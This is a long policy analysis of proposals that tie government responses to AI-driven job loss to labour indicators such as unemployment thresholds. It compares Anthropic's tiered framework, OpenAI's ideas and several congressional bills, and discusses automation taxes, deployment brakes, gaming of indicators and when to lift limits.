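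The middle tier begins at about 10 percent. Its main measure is longer unemployment benefits, with a reformed trigger that would work automatically and uniformly across states. Anthropic would add help for workers in the hardest-hit industries and monthly payments for people who have used up their benefits. Young people who can't find a first job could also receive these payments after documenting their search for a period.

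If unemployment rises above historical peaks, Anthropic expects the government to replace income for a large share of the workforce, possibly for years. Benefits would move toward a common minimum rather than depend on each person's previous salary. Anthropic does not yet recommend specific ways to pay for this, but the options it lists include taxes on AI use, a universal basic income and a national fund that owns stakes in AI companies. It would also phase out some earlier measures, such as a tax credit for keeping workers, which makes sense in a temporary slump but could do harm if most people had to live on something other than wages.

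The middle tier also contains the framework's only measure to restrain AI. At that level of disruption, Anthropic would support government rules and incentives to manage how quickly firms displace workers, provided they applied to every firm, since a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to the rest. Anthropic doesn't specify what the rules would require. Its shorter summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, gives only one example, an incentive for firms to displace workers gradually, which is much weaker than a regulation.

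### Problems with the 10 percent threshold

Ten percent unemployment is a late signal. In the Great Recession, US unemployment reached 10 percent only in October 2009, four months after the recession ended. The signal could come even later if displaced workers stop looking for jobs. Suppose a town has a labor force of 1,000, of whom 40 are unemployed. If everyone who loses a job looks for another, unemployment reaches 10 percent after 60 job losses. If half of them give up looking, it takes about 109 job losses.

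Anthropic sets no thresholds for the other labor measures it wants governments to watch. If unemployment stood at 6 percent while participation and wages fell steeply, officials would have to decide whether the middle tier had begun.

The top threshold is also unclear. Gizmodo's *What Happens If AI Causes 25% Unemployment?* assumes it means more than 25 percent, the peak of the Great Depression in 1933. But the highest monthly rate since the Second World War was just under 15 percent, in April 2020. At 18 percent unemployment, a government might be in the top tier or well short of it, depending on which peak is the benchmark.

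None of the tiers requires evidence that AI caused the disruption, although Anthropic's stated aim is to match the response to disruption caused by AI. Unemployment passed 10 percent in April 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, more than two years before ChatGPT's release. Longer benefits would have been appropriate then, but rules on the pace of AI displacement would not have helped.

So someone would have to judge the cause before using those rules. Anthropic proposes a small government unit that would track AI's spread through each industry and flag early signs that should trigger a response. The unit could collect evidence on causes, but Anthropic gives it no power to act and doesn't name anyone else who would decide. As it stands, the framework can guide legislators but would not trigger a response automatically.

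Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these choices. It sells systems that could displace workers, and its plan would set no limit on the pace of displacement until unemployment reached about two and a half times the November 2026 rate of 4.0 percent. The framework doesn't commit Anthropic to slow its own sales at any level of unemployment.

Other parts of the plan could cost Anthropic money. The company supports compulsory reporting by AI companies, including itself, and accepts that it may have to pay more tax. It has pledged $200 million for research on public policies and $150 million for an early-career fellowship program. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Amodei has suggested a 3 percent federal tax on revenue from the use of AI models, while acknowledging that it was not in his economic interest.

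Gizmodo was mildly skeptical. Its headline joked that Anthropic had "a concept of a plan", and the article noted that even AI companies can't say how many jobs will disappear. That uncertainty is a reason to have tiers. A more serious weakness is that Anthropic is most precise about spending public money and least precise about the rules that would restrain companies like itself.

### OpenAI's missing thresholds

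OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, published in April 2026, had proposed a looser version of the idea, called "adaptive safety nets". The government would first make sure that existing programs, such as unemployment insurance and food assistance, could handle a surge in demand. It would then define extra cash, training and wage insurance that would expand when disruption caused by AI passed set thresholds. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports that this support would start automatically and end once conditions stabilized.

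OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) names neither the indicators nor the thresholds for expanding the safety net, so nobody can tell whether the safety net would grow in a mild downturn or only in a depression. OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", and by June it had received more than 400 responses.

An online commentary by YLH objects that OpenAI doesn't say who would choose the indicators, set the thresholds and control the data. Whoever did so could prevent the extra support from ever starting, perhaps just by choosing which data to use. Suppose the threshold were 100,000 job cuts caused by AI in a year. The Challenger count of announced layoffs had already passed 142,000 by November 2026, but a count based on official notices like New York's would have been zero, because none of those notices had cited AI.

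*OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes OpenAI's paper as marketing and contrasts it with the company's lobbying. OpenAI now proposes audits and incident reports for advanced AI, but it urged California's governor to veto SB 1047, a bill that would have required both. Salvaggio grants that OpenAI may have objected to a state making such rules, or to the details. Soribel Feliz, a former adviser on AI policy in the US Senate, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI deserved credit for putting the ideas on paper, though most of them were not new.

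OpenAI's motives don't determine whether its proposal is good, but they matter because the proposal is so unfinished. If Congress adopted it, OpenAI would have a strong interest in how Congress decided the missing details.

### The AI Dividend

Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, proposed an "AI Dividend" in April 2026 while running for Congress. The money would go to direct payments to Americans, to training and education, and to public oversight of AI. Bores, in *AI Is Moving Fast*, lists three conditions that could start the program:

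- a sustained fall in labor force participation
- falling or stagnating pay in the industries that AI affects
- a rapid rise in productivity due to AI without matching growth in jobs

Bores wants these conditions to start the payments without "political discretion", but attaches no numbers to them. An official would have to decide how long a fall must last to count as "sustained", which is the kind of discretion an automatic trigger is supposed to remove. For example, productivity growth jumped in the third quarter of 2026 and employers cut jobs in November, but whether that meets the last condition depends on how many months count and how much of the growth came from AI.

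The conditions also differ in how much officials must know about causes. A trigger based on participation would not require them to determine why it fell, so it would often respond to causes other than AI, such as retirement. The other two conditions require officials to identify AI's effects. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* quotes a policy memo that promises payments "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers", which suggests that Bores wants proof that AI caused the displacement.

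Bores's wording seems to make any one of the three conditions enough to start the payments. That makes a missed alarm less likely but false alarms more common. If each condition gave a false alarm in 10 percent of quiet years, independently of the others, there would be at least one false alarm in 27 percent of quiet years (1 − 0.9³). Requiring all three conditions would reduce that to 0.1 percent, but the payments might never start.

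Part of the money would come from a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. The government would also receive warrants, which are rights to buy shares in AI companies at a fixed price well above the current one. For example, a warrant might let the government buy a $100 share for $300. The government would gain $200 per share if the price rose to $500, and nothing if it stayed at $100. Bores expects the warrants to pay off when AI companies succeed in replacing workers, which is when people would need the money. They would be less useful if most of the profit from replacing workers went to the employers that use AI.

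### Bills in Congress

Senator Ron Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, released in October 2026, sets a threshold of 8.5 percent unemployment, at which workers could receive benefits for 52 weeks instead of the usual maximum of 26 (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). The federal government would also pay the full cost of Extended Benefits (U.S. Senate, 2026, *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act*, draft text), which would remove states' main reason for refusing the more generous formulas.

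Wyden's bill builds on an earlier one with lower thresholds. The earlier bill would add 13 weeks of benefits when a state's or the nation's three-month average unemployment rate reached 5.5 percent (Office of Senator Bennet, 2025). It would also add them if the national rate rose half a percentage point above its low of the past year. This second trigger is the Sahm rule, so the false alarm of August 2024 would have extended benefits across the country.

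Workers would get the longer benefits regardless of why they are unemployed. But the bill would also create "Transition Wages", up to 26 more weeks of support during retraining for people whose jobs technology has displaced. A claims clerk deciding who qualifies might have as much trouble proving that AI caused a job loss as workers once had proving that foreign trade did. A separate jobseeker's allowance, described in the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), would support gig workers and others whom unemployment insurance doesn't cover. Blake notes that the bill is unlikely to pass a Senate where Democrats lack a majority.

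The AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced in the House in August 2026, would use unemployment to set a tax on AI companies. The revenue would fund jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure and child care. According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a company would pay the greater of 2 percent of the value of the tokens it processes and 3 percent of its revenue from AI services and certain related transactions. A company with tokens worth $12 billion and $10 billion in such revenue would pay $300 million, because 2 percent of the tokens' value is only $240 million.

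These rates apply while an unemployment measure called U-4 is at or below 5 percent, and they rise when U-4 goes higher. U-4 also counts discouraged workers, people who want a job but have stopped looking because they think there are none for them. It therefore includes some of the people the official rate misses when they leave the labor force. In the earlier example of 20 laid-off clerks who stop looking for work, the official rate rises only to 4.1 percent, but U-4 would reach 6 percent if they stopped because they saw no openings.

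The tax starts before unemployment rises, so the jobs program would have some money ready, like a bank that has built up its buffer in advance. But the rate would also rise in a recession that had nothing to do with AI. The Treasury could suspend the tax in an extraordinary national emergency, but an ordinary recession might not qualify.

According to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026), Senator Brian Schatz was preparing a bill that would take effect if unemployment exceeded 5.5 percent for two quarters. Regulators and the officials who run grant and loan programs would then have to prioritize employment in their decisions. The requirement would start automatically, but officials would decide how to meet it. A regulator might approve driverless trucks more slowly, or might change very little.

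### What the proposals have in common

| Proposal | Indicator | Threshold | Attribution test | Decision-maker | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Unemployment; other labor measures alongside | About 5%; about 10%; above historical peaks | None | Not specified | Accounts and training; longer benefits and rules on the pace of displacement; replacement of income |
| OpenAI | Disruption caused by AI, not defined | Not specified | Implied, not defined | Automatic, but nobody named to set thresholds | Cash, training, wage insurance |
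| Bores | Participation, wages, productivity and job growth | Not specified | Needed for two of the three conditions | Intended to be automatic | Payments, training, AI oversight |
| Wyden | Unemployment | 8.5% for 52 weeks of benefits | None for longer benefits; needed for Transition Wages | Automatic for longer benefits | Longer benefits, support during retraining |
| Casar | U-4 | Above 5% | None | Automatic; Treasury can suspend the tax | Higher tax on AI, more money for public jobs |
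| Schatz | Unemployment | Above 5.5% for two quarters | None | Automatic start; agencies choose measures | Priority for employment in federal decisions |

Most of these triggers release money, and very few would slow AI. Anthropic's rules on the pace of displacement are the clearest exception. Casar's tax is a partial exception, because Casar wrote in The American Prospect that it was meant "both to slow down job loss" and to pay for a jobs program. At the starting rates, it would slow job loss only slightly. If an AI system does a clerk's work for half the clerk's pay, a 3 percent tax that the developer passes on in full raises the cost from 50 to 51.5 cents for each dollar of pay, so the employer would still save almost half.

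Income support creates fewer opponents among AI companies and their customers than a limit on deployment would. The proposed thresholds would also trigger financial measures first. If unemployment climbed steadily from 4 percent, Casar's tax would probably rise first, followed by Schatz's duties, Wyden's longest benefits, and finally Anthropic's rules on displacement. That order limits false alarms, but the rules on displacement would take effect after most of the job losses they were meant to slow.

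All six proposals rely on labor data. Some academic proposals look more widely. One would recalibrate its thresholds every year using indicators of democratic health. This could keep a threshold from becoming outdated, as the one for the insured unemployment rate in Extended Benefits did. However, a government that had weakened democracy could use the yearly review to make the trigger harder to set off. Another academic proposal sets a threshold for sharing the gains from automation, so it too is mainly about money.

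Even when they use labor data, the proposals favor national totals over the early indicators that researchers have found most informative. None of them uses data on the hiring of young workers. None of their unemployment thresholds would have been reached in late 2026, although young workers had already fallen well behind in the jobs most exposed to AI.

### Acting before any indicator moves

Some politicians would act without waiting for a threshold. In December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause on advanced AI. Such a pause would not depend on an indicator or require proof that AI has already put people out of work. It could also address dangers that do not show up in social statistics beforehand.

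Whether a pause is better than a trigger depends partly on how accurate the indicators are. Suppose an indicator misses 20 percent of harms and gives a false alarm in 10 percent of quiet periods, and w is again the weight a government puts on missed harms. Following the indicator gives a loss of 0.2w + 0.1(1 − w), while always acting gives a loss of 1 − w, so acting without waiting is better only if w is above about 0.82. If the indicator instead missed 40 percent of harms and gave false alarms in 30 percent of quiet periods, acting without waiting would be better for any w above about 0.64, and never acting would be better for any w below about 0.33. Less accurate indicators therefore strengthen both the case for an immediate pause and the case for leaving AI alone.

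The calculation treats a pause as preventing the harm. This is doubtful for jobs, because employers could keep using the models they already have. A pause would also need an ending condition, so anyone who started one without an indicator would still need evidence to decide when to lift it.

Other proposals would tax or spend without waiting for unemployment to rise. Osmonbekov describes a bill from Sanders that would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, and give Americans a share of the companies. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would tax the industry to pay for training and a stronger safety net. The technologist Jason Goldman praises Kelly's bill for protecting workers "before the disruption hits" in a collection of endorsements from the senator's office, *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026). Training takes time to organize, so starting early is useful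 even if nobody knows how many workers will need it. But the government may train people for jobs that AI later takes over.

Other proposals would strengthen ordinary unemployment insurance, whatever the cause of the job loss. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, published in October 2026, recommends higher and longer benefits, broader eligibility and better data systems. It warns that a separate program for AI would make it difficult to decide who qualifies and could be hard to renew in Congress. Trade Adjustment Assistance had both problems. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research organization, similarly argues in *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) that uncertainty about AI does not justify failing to help workers today.

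This approach avoids the attribution problem, and its benefits would help in an ordinary recession even if AI never caused mass unemployment. But it may be too small for sweeping job losses, which Monroe (2026) argues in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* would require other policies. Unemployment insurance gives people time to find another job, but more time is of limited help if employers no longer need them. A government could improve the ordinary system now and keep a trigger for larger measures, but the trigger would have to distinguish a long recession from a lasting fall in the demand for workers.

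## Slowing deployment after a trigger fires

Few of the proposed triggers would slow AI. Slowing deployment is worthwhile only if the benefits outweigh the harm from delay. Economists have compared the two mainly for earlier automation, such as industrial robots and office software, and several of their models support a modest tax on automation that declines over time.

### The case for a temporary tax

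*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) assumes that once a machine can do a job, pay for that job can't stay above the machine's cost. If an AI system does a claims clerk's work for $20 an hour, clerks earn $20. A 10 percent tax on the system raises both its cost and clerks' pay to $22.

Slowing deployment helps because people change occupations slowly. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that only 2.7 percent of US workers in disrupted routine jobs moved to other work each year. At that rate, ignoring retirement, about three-quarters of them would still be in those jobs after ten years (e^(−0.27) ≈ 0.76).

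Lehr and Restrepo fitted their model to the automation of clerical, sales, production and transport jobs since the mid-1980s. The affected workers' incomes fell 12 percent by 2000 and recovered only by 2025. The best policy would have been to tax the technology at 7.5 to 10 percent for the first decade and then gradually phase out the tax. This would have turned a welfare loss of 1 to 3 percent for these workers into a gain of up to 1 percent.

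In the same economic model, slowing invention brought no gain, which supports taxing the use of AI rather than delaying new AI systems. A small tax mainly stops the uses of AI that save almost nothing. If a system costs $19.50 an hour and a clerk costs $20, a 5 percent tax keeps the clerk in work, and society gives up a saving of only 50 cents an hour. If the system costs $10 an hour, the employer still uses it and pays the tax, which the government can give to households. Slower invention would raise costs for every user and bring in no revenue.

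The tax would be unnecessary if governments could identify every displaced worker and pay them directly, but Lehr and Restrepo doubt that governments can. They cite research on Chinese imports, which found that Trade Adjustment Assistance payments rose by less than one cent for each dollar of labor income lost to trade. A tax on the technology supports clerks' pay without anyone having to certify why the clerks are struggling.

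*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) gives a reason for slowing automation that doesn't depend on caring about inequality. Displaced workers are short of money in the first years, while they look for new work, and can't borrow enough against their future earnings. Firms use market interest rates to decide how much to automate, and those rates don't reflect how badly these workers need income then. Slower automation gives them more income in those years.

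In a model fitted to US data since 1980, the best tax starts at about 5 percent, peaks at around 7 percent after a decade and is close to zero by year 25. With this tax, automation takes 22 years to get halfway to its final level, instead of 16. Workers in automated occupations gain welfare equivalent to a 0.80 percent increase in consumption, while other workers lose the equivalent of 0.19 percent and new generations lose 0.08 percent.

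The overall gain is 0.20 percent, or $100 a year for a household that spends $50,000. An earlier working paper of the same name (Beraja and Zorzi 2022) put the gain at 4 percent, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on the model's design. AI could also differ from earlier automation. The gain was larger in experiments where pay in automated occupations fell behind faster. The gain was 0.19 percent when Beraja and Zorzi assumed the technology wears out twice as fast, as AI software might.

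In both models, the tax begins as the technology arrives. A tax triggered by high unemployment would start after some of the years in which it does the most good.

Waiting to slow deployment has another drawback if AI becomes able to do most work. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, study policies that guide innovation toward technology that raises demand for workers. The benefits of such steering are greater when safety nets work badly. These benefits first grow as technology makes labor less valuable, then shrink past a threshold, where the best policy shifts toward redistribution. A slowdown triggered only by very high unemployment could therefore begin when it is already becoming less useful.

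INET's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek's plain-language account of this research, contrasts driverless vehicles with AI assistants that guide less-skilled workers through complex tasks. A government that followed this reasoning would slow the deployment of driverless vehicles but not of these assistants.

*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that, in its model, taxing AI becomes optimal when people in cognitive jobs start to consider switching to manual ones. This condition is closer to a trigger, and a government could look for it in surveys of job seekers, and later in records of office workers who take manual jobs.

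### The layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that competing firms can automate so much that they hurt themselves. Laid-off workers spend less, but the firm that dismissed them bears only part of the lost sales, and its rivals bear the rest.

Let s be the saving from automating one task, ℓ the sales that the whole industry loses as a result, N the number of equal firms, and k a measure of how quickly further tasks become harder to automate. The share of tasks that each firm automates is

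(s − ℓ/N) / k

The share that would give all the firms the highest combined profit is

(s − ℓ) / k

In the paper's illustrative case, a task costs $1 when a person does it and 30 cents when AI does, so s is 0.70. Displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits, which leaves 70 percent unrecovered. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so ℓ is 0.5 × 0.70, or 0.35. With seven firms and k equal to 1, each firm automates 65 percent of its tasks, although all of them would earn more if each automated 35 percent. A tax of 30 cents per automated task, equal to the sales rivals lose when a firm automates that task, would reduce automation to 35 percent. The 3 percent revenue tax in Representative Casar's bill would add less than a cent to AI's 30-cent cost.

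Most forms of support would not change how much firms automate. In the model, a universal basic income raises a firm's sales by the same amount however much it automates. A tax on profits has no effect either, because the level of automation that maximizes profit before tax also maximizes it after tax. Retraining and wage insurance do reduce over-automation, because they replace more of the income that displaced workers lose.

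The result depends heavily on its assumptions, including the unrealistic one that claims clerks spend half of their income on insurance. If they spent 5 percent, the seven firms would automate 69.5 percent of tasks, only 3 percentage points above the ideal of 66.5 percent. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a model of one industry understates the problem, because laid-off workers also buy less from every other industry.

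The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. If they spent half, firms would automate about 61 percent instead of 65. More seriously, the industry's output stays the same however far spending falls, so weak demand only lowers prices. Lower prices hurt the firms but help their customers, and the paper's measure of welfare leaves out the benefit to customers. The model also has no central bank, which would normally cut interest rates when spending weakened.

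If the trap were real, profits would fall in the industries with the most layoffs, whereas cheaper technology normally raises profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that displacement is not yet large enough for this fall in profits to be visible. A falling labor share would not be a sign of the trap, since it means owners get a larger part of business income. A government could make falling profits in exposed industries one condition for a large automation tax.

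### What slowing would cost

Suppose AI would add one percentage point to US output each year for ten years. Delaying these gains by a year would leave output one point lower in each of those ten years, for a total loss of 10 percent of a year's output. In an economy of about $30 trillion, that is $3 trillion. A modest tax would cost far less, because most valuable uses would continue.

Delaying the use of AI in medicine can do harm that money can't repair. If a system for reading scans would prevent 500 deaths a year, holding it back for two years would result in 1,000 preventable deaths. A limit on replacing radiologists need not cause these deaths, since hospitals could still use the system alongside them, but it would where a hospital had too few radiologists to check every scan. A law that slows deployment should therefore exempt research and allow exceptions where staff are scarce.

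Supporting workers avoids these losses, but adequate support would be expensive. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that matching the tax's benefit to displaced workers would take payments averaging $19,116 each, or about $1.1 trillion. Trade Adjustment Assistance at its 2022 budget would be worth only $27.6 billion over the same period. However, the payments would move money from some people to others, so society as a whole would bear only the work of finding the right recipients and any harm done by higher taxes. The $1.1 trillion figure is therefore better evidence that legislators would resist paying for full support than that such support is wasteful.

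In a May webinar at the Economic Policy Institute (2026), the economists Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer questioned whether AI needs special treatment. They see it as another technological shock until evidence shows otherwise, and blame workers' difficulties mainly on employers' excessive power. They prefer stronger unions, better social insurance and low unemployment as remedies, but the webinar notes also list a token tax as a way to slow the use of AI.

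Low unemployment reduces the need to slow deployment. If clerks can find other work within months, few of them suffer the long loss of income that Lehr and Restrepo use to justify a tax. The case for slowing deployment is strongest when jobs are scarce and the safety net is weak.

### Brakes that an indicator could switch on

Brookings' June 2026 framework, *Getting to all-of-the-above*, uses "brakes" to mean measures that slow the automation of jobs without discouraging AI in general. States have enacted a limited number, mainly in health care, education and creative work. In 2025, Illinois prohibited using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. A 2024 California law requires human judgment when algorithms help decide sensitive matters, such as whether a health insurer will pay for treatment, and other states have passed similar laws. Some pending bills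 would make employers assess the effects of automation before introducing it.

The laws that Brookings describes aren't tied to an indicator, but a legislature could write similar measures in advance and bring them into force when an indicator crosses a threshold.

| Instrument | How an indicator could switch it on | Likely speed | Indicator it might move back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation or token tax | The law sets higher rates for worse readings | Next tax period, if companies already report their AI use | Hiring and pay in exposed jobs |
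| Required human roles | Minimum staffing levels come into force | Weeks if the staff are still there, much longer if they have left | Employment in the protected occupation |
| Staged licensing | Regulators lengthen each stage of approval | Immediate for new systems, no effect on approved ones | Spread of AI in the licensed field |
| Longer notice of layoffs | Employers must wait longer before replacing staff | Immediate for new layoffs | Monthly layoffs, but not hiring |

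A token tax is the easiest of these to collect, because developers already bill customers for tokens. But it is poorly targeted, since it also taxes AI use that helps workers do more, such as a clerk using AI to settle more claims. An automation tax avoids this problem but requires officials to know which tasks a firm has automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think officials could estimate this from payroll records, purchasing records and compulsory reports.

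Governments can also use gentler tax measures. Beraja and Zorzi point out that many tax codes subsidize investment in equipment, so a government could temporarily reduce those subsidies instead of adding a tax. South Korea has cut its tax credits for automation. INET suggests lower taxes on labor, which would make clerks cheaper to employ without making AI more expensive.

Required human roles protect jobs most directly. For example, a law could require one clerk for every 5,000 claims that an insurer settles with AI. But the clerks might have little useful work to do, and the requirement could remain after the reason for it is gone. Staged licensing suits work where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital might use an AI system under full supervision for a year, then with spot checks, and then without supervision. When the indicator crossed its threshold, each stage could last twice as long.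 In occupations without licenses, such as claims work, the government would have to create a licensing system first.

Requiring a longer notice period is simple and cheap. If employers had to give six months' notice instead of two, displaced clerks would have four more months to look for work while being paid. Young people would gain nothing, because a firm doesn't have to give notice when it decides not to advertise a job. It might even hire fewer of them, since dismissing them later would take longer.

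Each brake needs an indicator that it can influence. If a staffing rule saved 50,000 jobs, the US unemployment rate would fall by only about 0.03 percentage points, because the labor force is about 170 million. If the brake stayed on until national unemployment fell, its release would depend almost entirely on other events. Employment in the protected occupation would be a better test of whether the brake worked, although the government would still need to watch unemployment to see whether displaced workers were finding jobs elsewhere.

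### Slowing alone or together

A firm that slows deployment alone can lose money even if every firm would gain from slowing together. The profit formula in *The AI Layoff Trap* shows why. The figures below use the same seven-firm example and give the change in one firm's profit compared with no automation, in cents per dollar of its original wage bill.

| | Other six automate 35% | Other six automate 65% |
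|---|---|---|
| This firm automates 35% | +6.1 | −2.9 |
| This firm automates 65% | +10.6 | +1.6 |

Each firm earns more by automating 65 percent of its tasks, whatever the others do. A promise to hold back would therefore be hard to keep, even if all seven firms understood that they would be better off if they all held back. An agreement among four of them would help only a little. The four would automate 50 percent of their tasks while the other three stayed at 65 percent, and each member would still have a reason to leave.

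Anthropic's demand that any limits apply to every firm is reasonable for a law, but it also excuses every company from acting before the law exists. A national government can meet the demand at home by applying one rule to every employer and every AI system used in the country, whoever developed it.

Foreign competition is harder to deal with. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn that if one country taxed automation, firms might adopt AI elsewhere. They suggest international coordination or a border adjustment like those in climate policy. The European Union, for example, charges importers for the carbon emitted in making goods such as steel and cement, so that foreign producers can't undercut domestic ones by polluting more.

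Applying this to AI would require records that customs officers can't collect. An insurer could send its claims to a foreign company that settles them with AI, and the results would come back as data. The tax authority could instead charge the domestic insurer for the AI work it buys abroad. Many countries already collect value-added tax on imported business services from the buyer. The foreign company would have to disclose how much of the work AI had done, and governments would need to agree on how to audit these disclosures.

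Countries would also have to agree on when to act. Suppose two neighbors adopt the same tax and the same threshold of 8 percent unemployment. If unemployment is 9 percent in one and 5 percent in the other, only the first applies the tax, and it does so when its firms are weakest. They could use a joint indicator, but the second country would then slow AI for its neighbor's sake. A more realistic agreement would let each country set its own limits and commit the others to help enforce those limits on services sold in that country.

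The problem is smaller for work that has to happen locally. A foreign hospital can't easily take over a local one's nursing, and parents won't send young children abroad for school. A country acting alone could start by slowing deployment in such services, and leave software and call centers until other countries joined. These local jobs are the easiest to protect, but they may not be the ones AI threatens most.

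### When the indicator becomes a target

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once a government relies on it for control, which is now called Goodhart's law. People change their behavior to affect the statistic, so it no longer measures what it used to.

A developer could lower its bill under a token tax by changing how its model divides text into tokens. If a token averages four characters, a report of 8,000 characters takes 2,000 tokens. If the developer redesigned its tokens to average eight characters, the same report would take only 1,000. The AI system would do the same work, but a tax on each token would raise half as much, and an official who tracked token counts would conclude that AI use had fallen. Taxing the price of the tokens, as Casar's bill does, avoids this problem but gives companies a reason to charge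 for something else, such as a monthly subscription.

Employers could also manipulate a job count. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 claims staff, and a limit on AI takes effect if that number falls below 90 percent of its original level. The insurer cuts 200 claims clerks and gives 120 salespeople the title "claims and sales adviser". Its reported claims staff is now 920, above the threshold of 900, so the limit doesn't take effect. Before the rule existed, the insurer had no reason to change those titles, and the count was a fair guide to how many people did claims work.

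A government can make manipulation harder by using several indicators from different sources and auditing a random sample of firms. Surveys of workers are less open to manipulation than reports from employers, since workers have little to gain from a false answer. Companies also have less reason to manipulate an indicator that officials use only to decide where to investigate than one that automatically costs them money.

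### When the figures stop or the statistician goes

Governments can interfere with an indicator too. In August 2025, President Trump fired the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, who had a four-year term, hours after the agency published a weak jobs report. The report cut earlier estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. The agency's staff and methods stayed in place, so the firing is not evidence that later figures were false. But even if the next commissioner resists any pressure, the public may trust the figures less, and companies facing a costly limit could cite the firing to dispute them.

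A series can also fail without anyone trying to influence it. The federal government shut down from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and the bureau did not carry out the October household survey. So there is no official unemployment rate for that month, the only gap since the monthly series began in 1948. The bureau could collect October payroll figures later because employers keep records, but it judged that it could not ask people afterward whether they had been looking for work.

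One missing month of data can disable a trigger for more than a month. The Sahm rule uses a three-month average, so the October, November and December readings all depended on the missing October figure. A law should specify a substitute in advance, such as the average of the two available months or the number of people claiming unemployment benefits, which states count every week.

The law must also specify what happens while the figure is missing. If the limit lapses, a government that dislikes it can end it by failing to fund the survey. If a missing figure starts a limit, opponents of AI gain from disrupting the statistics. Neither side gains much if the law keeps the current policy for a few months and then switches to the substitute figure.

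Legislators could also protect the statisticians by allowing them to be dismissed only for misconduct, funding key surveys for several years at a time, and publishing the methods before the trigger takes effect. The statistical office should not decide whether to slow AI, because every revision to its data would then look like a policy decision.

### Who decides, and with what authority

Guided discretion would let officials put off an unpopular decision, while an automatic brake would slow AI even in a recession that AI didn't cause. A government could combine the two. Crossing the threshold would automatically lengthen notice periods for 90 days, which would do little harm if the alarm were false. During that time, an independent panel would have to publish its view of how much AI had contributed and decide whether to use a tax or staffing rules.

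The law should also specify what happens to the longer notice periods if the panel makes no decision. If they expired automatically, a hesitant panel could end them by doing nothing. Extending them once, for another 90 days, would give employers a reason to press for a decision, and employers have lawyers and lobbyists to do this, unlike people who were never hired.

In the United States, a federal automation tax would need an act of Congress, which could let the rate follow an indicator. In 1928 the Supreme Court upheld a law that allowed the president to adjust tariffs to match differences between foreign and domestic production costs. But in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that agencies need clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance. A department that relied on a vague older law to limit AI across the economy would probably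 lose in court.

States could act sooner in the occupations they license, such as teaching and nursing. According to the Economic Policy Institute's webinar notes, the biggest concern at the state level is preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

### Lifting the slowdown

In the economic models, slowing deployment is a way to help people who chose their occupations before the technology arrived. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017), in *Should Robots be Taxed?*, find that it is best to tax robots while current routine workers who can no longer change occupations are still in the labor force. Once they retire, the best tax is zero, because younger people can choose other work from the start.

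This suggests that the government could phase out the limit without waiting for unemployment to return to its old level. It could count the people who worked in an occupation when the limit began and reduce the limit as they changed jobs or retired. Lehr and Restrepo assume that about 2 percent of workers retire each year, in addition to the 2.7 percent who change jobs. At those rates, about 62 percent of the original group would remain after ten years, so a tax that began at 10 percent would fall to about 6.2 percent. Such a schedule would also give young people a reason not to count on the protected jobs lasting.

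A limit on deployment may turn out to be a mistake, so the law should let the panel end it early if later evidence shows that AI was not an important cause of the change that fired the trigger, or if the limit is blocking treatments or other services that people urgently need. The law should also set a date on which every limit expires unless the legislature renews it.

A slowdown may also need to end because it can no longer succeed. If AI becomes so cheap that only a very high tax on it would keep clerks employed, Korinek and Stiglitz's reasoning favors sharing the income from AI instead of defending the jobs. Officials could track the tax needed to keep a clerk competitive. If a clerk costs $20 an hour, that tax is about 11 percent when the AI system costs $18 and 900 percent when it costs $2. Before lifting the limit, the government would need another way to get income to the clerks,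 because most of them could lose their jobs at once.
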